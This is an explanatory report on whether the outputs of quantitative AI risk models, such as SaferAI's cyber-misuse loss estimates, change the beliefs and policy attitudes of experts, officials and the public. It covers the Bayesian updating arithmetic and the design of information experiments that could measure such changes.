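# Whether quantitative model outputs change stakeholder attitudes toward AI safety measures

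## The question, and what an AI risk model reports

A risk model uses assumptions and data to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure in a nuclear plant. In the last few years, researchers have begun to build risk models for artificial intelligence (AI). One might estimate, for example, how much more damage criminals would do if AI helped them break into company networks. A model's output may be a probability, an expected loss in dollars, a range, or the difference a precaution would make.

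People who build AI risk models hope that others will use the outputs. An AI company could consult them before it releases a system, and a regulator could use them to decide how much risk to tolerate. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for risk modelling. These uses assume that seeing a model's estimates will at least sometimes change what people think. Finding out whether it does requires studying people as well as improving the models.

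The number changes a person's attitude lastingly only after five steps. The person has to understand what the number measures, trust it enough to take it into account, revise their belief toward it, change their support for some safety measure as a result, and keep the new position over the following weeks. In the third step, the share of the distance between their old view and the number that they move is called their learning weight. If 70% of the people who reach each step get past it (an invented figure), only 17% of those who saw the number end up with a lasting change. Not everybody takes the steps in order. Someone may fail to follow the calculation at all and still conclude from its existence that serious people are worried.

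In this report, a belief is what a person holds to be true or probable, such as a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as mandatory testing of AI systems before release. A safety measure is a rule, practice or technical safeguard meant to reduce harm from AI, such as mandatory testing, licensing or a pause in development. People who hold the same belief about risk can have different attitudes to a safety measure. For example, two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% but disagree about licensing because one of them thinks it would not work.

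The audiences of interest are experts, officials (legislators, regulators and civil servants) and the public. Experts are an unusual audience because they supply many of the inputs to AI risk models. Officials can turn their attitudes into rules. The public is least involved in the calculation and will often see its result as one figure in a news story.

### How the calculation works

The research organisation SaferAI published a detailed recipe in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to attackers who use AI against computer networks. Both start from a definition of risk as a product, which for an attack has four factors:

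expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The modellers split cybercrime into scenarios, each with its own kind of attacker, target and method, because nobody can estimate those factors for cybercrime as a whole. Of the 560 possible combinations of the available categories, they kept nine, preferring attacks that had been common in the past, were realistic for the attacker, and would plausibly become easier with AI. The nine range from amateurs tricking firms by email to the most capable states conducting espionage, with ransomware gangs and infrastructure saboteurs in between.

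The probability of success takes the most work. An attack is a series of steps, and the modellers take theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that has 14 headings such as gaining initial access, moving sideways through a network and stealing data. A heading enters the scenario only if failure there would sink the whole attack. Each step then gets a probability on the condition that the attacker has got through the one before, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that the attack works:

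P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n−1)

If an attacker could use either of two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps makes the result sensitive to small changes in the same direction. An attack that requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

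The modellers first fill in all of this for a baseline world without useful AI, using police and industry statistics, case histories and review by specialists. To check the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one set, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging about that reviewer, but it is little evidence that the nine figures he accepted are accurate.

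Hardly any statistics exist for the world with AI, so experts estimate the missing numbers using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. Murray and colleagues used two in the cyber report, Cybench (40 security puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The experts see a task and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and that a criminal group has full access to that system. They then estimate the chance that the group gets through the step in question, or how many attempts it will make in a year. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers in a session run by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and answer again.

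This is slow. One ransomware scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted worked through only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the modellers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts.

The model links these pieces in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows which quantities depend on which. Here the four factors depend on the benchmark result, and the yearly loss depends on the factors. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers, because a best guess alone would be misleading. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely value is 10 and the curve runs from 5 to 45, the mean is 15. A computer then picks an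 expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's curves, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Together, the results form the model's output, a distribution of expected annual loss.

The range is easy to misread. It shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss. It leaves out chance variation between years, so it does not give the probability that next year's losses will exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues add in the methodology paper that their approach probably understates the total where rare, enormous losses account for much of the risk. An official who takes the top of the range for a worst case has misunderstood the estimate before trust or persuasion becomes relevant.

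### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. With the 2025 AI, expected losses rose proportionally most for email fraud by amateurs. AI raised losses mostly by increasing the number of attacks in some scenarios and mostly by improving the attacks in others.

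For ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states, by contrast, expected losses fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The simulated experts explained that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the simulated experts often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Trimming a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the example above, cutting the top of the curve from 45 to 20 lowers the mean from 15 to about 11. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how a language model expresses uncertainty, and the same effect may have somewhat lowered the other seven results.

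The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human distribution also had such a heavy upper tail that its mean was higher than three quarters of the sampled values. A reader who sees only the mean will therefore get a much more alarming impression of the same output than one who sees the median.

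The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. If experts allow for disagreement, they should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This complicates the question of persuasion, because a reader who is unmoved by a dollar figure from these risk models may be stubborn or may be following that advice.

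The wider field is in a similar position. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, find no agreed standard for AI risk models and no way yet to check them against outcomes, since the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, many current estimates may be lower bounds. They also warn that policymakers may trust figures from simulated experts less than figures from people, even where the simulated ones are as good. That distrust has some basis, since an AI system is then helping to estimate the danger of AI systems. Their most useful suggestion for a sceptical reader is to compare how several risk models rank safeguards, because two models may give very different estimates of the annual loss and still rank the same safeguard higher.

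### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, 40 criminal groups attack a certain kind of company. Without AI, each group makes five attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2m. AI raises the number of attempts to eight and the success rate to 15%. A safeguard, such as a rule requiring AI companies to detect and block users who are preparing attacks, halves both increases.

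| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 5 | 10% | $2m | $40m |
| With AI | 40 | 8 | 15% | $2m | $96m |
| With AI and the safeguard | 40 | 6.5 | 12.5% | $2m | $65m |

In the table, AI adds $56m a year in losses and the safeguard removes $31m. Someone could accurately report that the safeguard removes 55% of the harm AI adds, that it cuts total losses by 32%, or that losses with the safeguard are still 63% higher than before AI. There is no reason to expect these three statements to have the same effect on a person deciding what they think of the rule.

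A reader could dispute nearly every cell. Even the baseline row, which looks the most solid, is uncertain because attackers do not disclose their numbers or failure rates, and victims keep quiet to protect their reputation. The 40 groups in the second row assume that AI attracts no new attackers, although easier success ought to attract more. With 60 groups, the loss with AI is $144m. (The real cyber models do estimate a change in the number of attackers, but they do not link it to the probability of success.) The 15% is an expert's guess about what a test score means in real attacks; if the plausible range is 8% to 30%, the loss with AI is between $51m and $192m. Damage per success stays at $2m only if AI does not help attackers pick richer victims. The table also does not include how defenders would react.

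The safeguard row is the most vulnerable to wrong guesses, because it depends on the guesses above it and on further guesses about the rule's effects. If the rule lowers the success rate as stated but doesn't reduce the number of attempts, the loss is $80m and the saving, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to support the rule, shrinks from $31m to $16m.

Making estimates easy to dispute is one of the modellers' main aims. An estimate of 15% is easier to show wrong than a claim that AI "significantly" increases cybercrime, and a critic can say which cell they reject and what value they would use instead. Murray and colleagues hope that specific numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the example, most of that disagreement would concern two cells, attempts and success rate, which contribute 54% and 46% of the proportional increase when it is split by logarithms,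 as in the cyber report.

### Other kinds of number

Most of the numbers about AI that reach the public are very different from those in this table. A timeline forecast gives a date, or a spread of dates, by which AI will be able to do something, but it doesn't cover harms or safeguards. The cyber models estimate the loss for a given level of AI ability, but not when AI will reach that level. Estimating the expected loss in 2028 would require both a timeline forecast and a cyber model.

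A probability of doom, or p(doom), is one person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Readers can accept or reject the figure, but they cannot tell from it alone which event the forecaster has in mind, what steps would lead there, or what would lower the probability. A table of scenarios and safeguards is a different stimulus, so a study that found no effect for one would not show that the other has no effect.

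Lohn (2026) also raises a deeper objection to the single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that probability handles randomness well but ignorance badly, and that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side is known to have a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides are known not to. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so the best estimate is perhaps 1/3. One could also give each hidden side an even chance of a star and get 5/12. That second estimate supports Lohn's argument, because it shows that the single probability depends on a convention for handling ignorance, which the listener is never told.

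Lohn proposes reporting the other two figures, which he calls Belief (the strength of the evidence for an outcome) and Plausibility (what remains after subtracting the evidence against it). Belief here is a technical term, narrower than belief in the ordinary sense. An expert's view then becomes three numbers that sum to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The ordinary probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. A stated 25% could therefore stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from someone who claims to know all they need to know, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from someone who has almost no evidence either way.

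Lohn applies this to a study in which one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. The two groups could, arithmetically, have had identical evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005 each, and differed only over the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Lohn does not think they agreed to that extent, since their arguments suggest otherwise, but he complains that nobody asked the question that would have shown whether they did.

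Lohn acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. The rules for combining experts' judgments give very different answers. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both leave the remaining probability unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Experts also have more practice giving probabilities than answering the new questions, so their answers to the new questions could well be less accurate.

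Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI made a case for numbers that answers the CSET brief in substance, though it appeared some months earlier. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, they agree that gaps in knowledge dominate the uncertainty about AI, but argue that numbers can express that uncertainty if analysts report enough of them. They recommend a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Its levels run from naming a hazard, through a single best estimate, to a full curve of possible losses and finally a family of curves whose spread shows how far the experts disagree. A p(doom) falls in the middle levels. Touzet and colleagues also warn against giving figures too much weight because they look precise. Murray and colleagues considered the mathematics behind Belief and Plausibility for their method. They grant that it represents ignorance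 cleanly, but did not use it because the computation can be heavy and the results hard to compare.

The objection seems to apply much more strongly to p(doom) than to the cyber models. Lohn accepts that cyberattacks are common enough that probability methods often suit them. But the objection still applies in part to the cyber models, because although their baselines rest on a record of real attacks, their estimates of what AI adds rest on judgment about things that have mostly not happened yet. Jackson and colleagues, who include Lohn and several of the SaferAI modellers, leave open which formalism suits which risk.

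Lohn also briefly makes a prediction about attitudes. Where ignorance is large, Plausibility will also be large, and he expects that such alarming figures may motivate more aggressive policy. A quick study of a few hundred people could test this.

### The state of direct testing

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have run that test. There is also no known randomised experiment that compares the attitudes of people who have seen the full output of an AI risk model, including its scenarios, ranges and the effect of a safeguard, with the attitudes of people who have not. The search for such studies was limited and could have missed a recent or unpublished one. In a conventional design, one group would read about a threat and a proposed rule in words, and another would read the same text with a table like the one above. Both groups would state their support for the rule immediately and again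 a month later.

Direct evidence exists for simpler numbers about AI. Researchers have shown members of the public forecasts of automation and probabilities of catastrophe, had experts and forecasters debate their estimates, and asked experts again after new measurements of AI came in. For outputs that resemble those of a full risk model, the evidence comes from other fields, where citizens saw climate or epidemic projections and officials saw forecasts or study results on topics such as development policy. Those outputs share the format of an AI risk model's but differ in how much of a track record supports them, which is likely to matter most when stakeholders decide whether to trust the number.

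## How far a number should move a belief, and how the movement is measured

Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2%. She reads a risk model's estimate of 10%, then gives her own estimate as 4%. Whether she moved far enough depends on how good her first estimate and the model's estimate are. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, gives a way to combine them.

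### What an ideal reader would do

The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is a person's probability for a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is their probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a legislator thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, which is odds of 1:49. An expert panel then issues a warning, which it would do 80% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds should rise to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. If the panel were equally likely to issue the warning either way, the ratio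 would be 1 and her probability should stay at 2%, even if the wording were alarming.

A reported estimate needs slightly different treatment, because it is somebody's measurement of a quantity that the reader has already estimated for herself. In the textbook case both estimates have bell-shaped errors that are independent of each other. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of its error. The ideal posterior is then a weighted average of the prior and the number shown, which economists call the signal:

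posterior = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

w = signal precision / (signal precision + prior precision)

The learning weight, w, is the fraction of the gap between her own estimate and the model's that an ideal reader should move. Suppose a reader thinks a type of cybercrime costs $40m a year and expects to be wrong by about $10m. A risk model's estimate is $100m, and she expects that to be wrong by about $30m. Precision is the inverse of the squared error, so the model's estimate is a ninth as precise as hers. That makes w 0.1, and she should move to $46m. If her own estimate were as rough as the model's, w would be 0.5 and she should move to $70m.

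The $30m is her judgment of how far off the risk model could be, and it need not match the modellers' published range. For example, SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed widely on ransomware, which is a reason to allow for more error than one published range suggests.

The simple formula also assumes that the reader's trust in a source stays the same whatever number it gives. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023) warn in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, a guide for economists, that people may find information less credible if it is too extreme. Someone whose initial estimate is 2% may therefore change it less when shown 60% than when shown 10%. That can be reasonable, since a very surprising number is some evidence that the source is unreliable.

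### When a small update is correct

The formula gives little weight to a doubtful source. People seem to do something similar, at least in economics. Haaland and colleagues report that people in one experiment revised their beliefs about ethnic discrimination more when the information came from experts than from ordinary people.

A reader is also justified in updating only slightly if her prior is well founded or already takes the number into account. A reader who reached her 2% after studying the risk model should not move again when a researcher shows her its output, because she would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, experts who supply a risk model's inputs should give its output less weight than equally well-informed outsiders would, because it partly reflects their own opinions.

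These explanations can be hard to separate. Haaland and colleagues' table of earlier results includes an inflation experiment by the economists Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia. People shown statistics such as the current inflation rate had a learning weight of 0.84 in the United States and 0.43 in Argentina. Many Argentines distrusted their government's inflation figures at the time, which could explain the difference. But the weight was also lower in Argentina when people saw the price changes of particular products (0.46, against 0.69 in the United States). High inflation had given Argentines a strong reason to keep track of prices, so they probably had better priors too.

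A person may also update only slightly because of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Researchers cannot distinguish this from justified doubt using the learning weight alone. The update may also be small because the number, though sound, is irrelevant to the person's crux, the question whose answer would change their view of the larger issue.

Large updates can also be mistakes. Murray and colleagues call their own cyber estimates illustrative, so a reader who adopted one outright would probably be overreacting. The learning weight found in an experiment, whether as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.9, therefore doesn't show on its own whether people are closed-minded or rational.

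### Percentage points or log-odds

The observed learning weight is the share of the gap that a person closes:

learning weight = (posterior − prior) / (number shown − prior)

The legislator moved 2 points of a possible 8, so her weight is 0.25. One can also measure the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale Bayes' rule becomes addition, so a given piece of evidence moves everyone the same distance wherever they start.

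| | Prior | Posterior | Number shown | Learning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Log-odds | −3.89 | −3.18 | −2.20 | 0.42 |

The two scales differ most for rare events. Someone who raises her estimate from 0.1% to 1% after seeing a figure of 10% has a learning weight of 0.09 in percentage points and 0.49 in log-odds. She now thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely, though her estimate hardly moved in percentage points. If a safety measure would cut the risk by a fixed proportion, she should also value it ten times as much. An analyst who works only in percentage points could miss most of the learning among people who began with very low probabilities.

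Percentage points are still the right scale for measuring changes in expected harm. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed amount of harm, going from 2% to 4% adds as much expected harm as going from 50% to 52%, although the first change requires far stronger evidence. A study of AI catastrophe should therefore report the change in percentage points and also the change in log-odds, which shows how strongly a person responded to the evidence.

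Many people answer 0%, but the log-odds of zero do not exist. Researchers can drop these people or replace the zero with a small value, and the choice affects the result. If a person goes from 0% to 1% after seeing a figure of 10%, treating the zero as 0.1% gives a learning weight of 0.49, and treating it as 0.01% gives 0.66. Offering answers such as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000" would help.

Answers of 50% are also hard to interpret. Haaland and colleagues cite research by Enke and Graeber that found that people who are unsure how to think about a question with two possible outcomes give answers closer to 50:50. A respondent who says 50% may mean that she has no idea. If she then sees a forecast of 10% and adopts it, she will appear to have become much less worried, although she may never have held a definite view.

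### The design of an information experiment

In an information experiment, researchers give randomly chosen people a piece of information and compare their answers with those of people who did not get it. For example, they might test whether seeing a 10% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe changes people's support for mandatory testing of AI systems.

Researchers begin by asking everyone for a prior, because without it they cannot tell which way a person should move. If half the participants start at 2% and half at 18%, and all of them move halfway to 10%, they end at 6% and 14%. Everyone's estimate has changed, but the average is still 10%. The question has to define the catastrophe, because people who imagine different events will give answers that aren't comparable. Haaland and colleagues also recommend asking how confident people are, which helps to separate a firm mistaken belief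 from a guess.

In many experiments, researchers pay people for accurate answers. Several studies in the guide found that payment narrows the gap between supporters of rival parties, apparently because some people otherwise give the answer that suits their side. Payment would work for questions that can be settled soon, such as what score an AI system will get on a benchmark next year, but not for questions about an AI catastrophe, since researchers cannot wait to see whether it happens.

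The researchers then assign people to groups at random. The control group can be passive, meaning it sees no number, or active, meaning it sees a different one. For example, the forecasters in the study that Lohn discussed gave either 0.1% or 25%, so researchers could truthfully show each figure to half the participants and tell everyone about both at the end. An active control is useful because reading about a catastrophe may itself frighten people or make them more attentive, and both groups have roughly that experience. A passive control is better for measuring the effect of publishing a number rather than not publishing it. To isolate the effect of the numbers, researchers can have the control group read the same scenario in words.

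Haaland and colleagues advise keeping the information short and neutral, with a graph to help people understand it. This advice is hard to follow when testing the full output of a risk model. A version that fits on one screen may leave out the scenarios and assumptions meant to make the estimate persuasive, while a longer version will lose some readers' attention.

After this, everyone gives a posterior and says how much they trust the source. The researchers should also ask about related beliefs, because information about one thing often changes beliefs about another. In one experiment the guide describes, people who learned about inflation also changed their expectations of economic growth. A person who sees a high probability of catastrophe may likewise conclude that powerful AI is coming soon. If she then supports mandatory testing, her reason could be that earlier date or a fear of losing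 her job, rather than the risk of catastrophe.

Researchers then measure attitudes by asking whether people support mandatory testing. They can also invite people to sign an anonymous petition or divide real money between organisations on either side of the question. Finally, they contact the same people again, usually one to eight weeks later, and repeat the main questions without showing the number.

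### Estimating the learning weight

Dividing each person's movement by their gap gives unstable results, because the gap can be close to zero. Researchers usually estimate one average learning weight with a regression, which fits a line to everybody's answers at once. Haaland and colleagues give this version:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × (treated × gap) + β₂ × treated + β₃ × gap + error

The change is the posterior minus the prior, the gap is the number shown minus the prior, and "treated" is 1 for people who saw the number and 0 for the others. The learning weight is β₁, and β₂ measures any shift among treated people that does not depend on their gap, such as a general increase in worry.

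The term β₃ accounts for people in the control group, who often move toward the number without having seen it. Some think harder the second time they answer, and others correct a typing error. If the control group closes 5% of the gap and the treated group closes 30%, β₁ is 0.25, whereas a study without a control group would have reported 0.30.

The calculation is shorter with an active control. If one group sees 0.1% and the other sees 25%, and their average posteriors are 4% and 9%, the learning weight is 5 / 24.9, or about 0.20.

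Estimates from economics vary widely. In Haaland and colleagues' table, the immediate weight is 0.32 for people shown a professional forecast of the chance of a recession, 0.39 for a professional inflation forecast and 0.62 for a fact about government debt. In one study, it is only 0.08 for students who saw what graduates in various subjects earn and then predicted their own earnings. People may reasonably think that an average is a poor guide to their own case. The recession forecast is the closest of these to an AI forecast because it is also a probability of a bad event, but recession forecasters have a track record, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack.

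Researchers also use such experiments to estimate how much a change in belief changes an attitude. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, shows that the usual methods give the most weight to the people who update their beliefs most, and those people may be unusual. For example, a homeowner whose decision to refinance depends on house prices has probably looked them up already, so a researcher's figure will hardly change her beliefs, even though those beliefs strongly affect what she does.

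In a made-up example, half the participants are well informed and have a learning weight of 0.1, and each one-unit rise in their belief raises their support for a measure by 4 points. The other half have a learning weight of 0.5, and the same rise in belief raises their support by 1 point. The true average effect is 2.5 points. If everyone sees the same pair of numbers in an active-control design, the usual method weights each group's effect by its learning weight and gives (0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6, which is 1.5. Balla-Elliott re-analysed six published studies with a method that counts everyone equally. The average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them and more than twice as large in two.

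None of the six was about AI, but the same could well happen with AI, since the people who care most about AI policy have probably read the most about it. For studies with a passive control group, Balla-Elliott's method requires researchers to measure how uncertain each person's prior was, which is another reason to ask people for a range.

### Demand effects and anchoring

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. For example, someone who reads that AI could kill everyone and is then asked about AI regulation can easily guess which answer would confirm the hypothesis.

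Economists have tried to measure how large experimenter demand effects can get. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told participants which result the researchers expected. Across 11 classic tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, pushed participants in opposite directions on the two sides of a comparison, as a dishonest researcher might. They tested four well-known comparisons with participants from a laboratory and two online platforms, and the pressure neither eliminated nor reversed the effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from the existing evidence that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

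A bias of 0.13 standard deviations matters little for large effects, but it could account for all of the effect on attitudes to AI policy, which may be only 0.1 standard deviations. Officials could also be more susceptible to this bias than online participants if they know that the study is about whether officials use evidence.

Haaland and colleagues list several remedies. Neutral wording makes the hypothesis harder to guess, and anonymity and real money make it less tempting to please the researcher. Researchers can also present the follow-up survey as an unrelated study, with a separate consent form and questions on other subjects. Participants who do not connect the two surveys have no reason to adjust their answers in the second to suit the first.

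Anchoring is a different distortion, in which people's numerical answers shift toward a number they have seen, whether or not it is informative. A participant who has just seen 10% may type a figure near 10 because that number is in her head. To check for this, researchers can show some people an irrelevant 10%, such as the share of a town's households that own a piano, and see whether their estimates of catastrophe move too. They can also show the risk as a percentage and ask for the updated belief in another form, such as verbal categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Asking again later also helps, because anchoring wears off quickly.

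Anchoring has less influence on a question such as "Do you support mandatory testing?", which doesn't require a number. If stated probabilities change a lot in an experiment but support does not, participants may have changed their beliefs without changing their policy views, or the number they saw may only have anchored their estimates.

### How many people a study needs

Two random groups will differ a little by luck, and a study needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from that luck. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. They measure the effect, d, in standard deviations of the outcome. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 2.8 times the standard error, so

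n per group = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The figures below use a less rounded numerator, 15.7. The last column shows the effect in terms of public support for a measure that half the population already favours.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | Change in support from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2.5 points |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 5 points |
| 0.15 | 700 | 7.5 points |
| 0.20 | 390 | 10 points |
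| 0.50 | 63 | 25 points |

Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. They plan for small effects because information usually changes attitudes less than beliefs. If 30% of participants drop out before the follow-up, a study needs 1,000 per group at the start to have 700 at the end.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably find. It is about 4/√n. This severely limits studies of officials. Even if all 650 members of the British House of Commons took part, 325 in each group, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.22 standard deviations, or 11 points of support. For an experiment on 50 regulators, it would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

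A study needs fewer people if it measures attitudes both before and after they see the information. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the earlier one, it needs only about half as many. Detecting a difference in response between two equally large subgroups, such as supporters of two parties, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

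### "No significant change" and "no change"

Suppose a study with 100 people per group finds that a risk estimate raised support for mandatory testing by 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −0.23 to 0.33. The result is not significant, but the study was too small to show that the estimate had no effect, since the data fit anything from a fall of 11 points in support to a rise of 16.

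An effect of 0.01 in a study with 5,000 people per group is also not significant, but its interval runs only from about −0.03 to 0.05, which gives good reason to believe that any average effect was very small. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the usual significance test cannot make this distinction because it can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

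An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure in which researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 in either direction. They then test whether the true effect is below 0.1 and above −0.1. If the data support both conclusions, they can reject any effect large enough to matter. The study with 5,000 people per group would pass this test, but the one with 100 would not.

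Researchers need to justify a margin of 0.1, because in a closely divided electorate a shift of 5 points could decide whether a measure passes. They might want a much narrower margin, which would require many more participants to test.

Small studies can also overstate the effects they find. With 100 people per group, an observed difference must be at least 0.28 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about 2.8 times the true effect.

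## Motivated reasoning and reasonable distrust

When a risk estimate barely changes someone's belief, they may not want to believe it, they may have good reasons to doubt it, or both. For example, an engineer who has spent years telling people that AI is safe would find a high estimate embarrassing, and she may notice faults in it that she would overlook in a low one. Researchers have tried for decades to distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable distrust. The evidence in this section comes from research on other subjects, mostly American political disputes.

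### Judging a study by its result

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

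Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect as 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Reading both studies apparently moved the two groups further apart. Supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

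The students first saw only a card with a study's result, and at that stage both camps reported moving with the evidence. Supporters moved up 1.3 points after the study that found deterrence and down 0.7 after the one that did not, while opponents moved up 0.4 and down 0.9. The camps diverged only after the students had read about the methods, seen criticisms of them and written short essays. By then, supporters said that even the study that found no deterrence had made them more favourable.

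If this pattern is general, a full risk model could be easier to resist than a headline figure, because a reluctant reader can attack each assumption. But Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment and did not find the early agreement again, so it is weak evidence for keeping risk reports short.

### Whether numerate people are more biased

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) suggest why people might reason like this. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends her friends and colleagues can make them stop trusting her. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right. On this account, people who are good with numbers should be the most biased, because they are best equipped to defend their group's position. This would be a problem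 for risk modellers, because their readers are unusually numerate.

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and then a table to interpret. Some people saw the results of a trial of a skin cream. Others saw what happened to crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns and in cities that had not. The researchers swapped the column headings at random, so that the same figures supported opposite conclusions for different people. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table:

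| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures favour gun control. The raw counts make it look harmful, because crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without, but the table includes many more cities with gun control.

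Most people (59%) got their table wrong. On the skin cream, numerate people did much better than others and politics made no difference. On guns, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and by 45 points among those who had answered seven. Numeracy helped people find a correct answer they liked, but made little difference when they disliked it. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people worked out the percentages only when the quick, wrong reading did not suit them.

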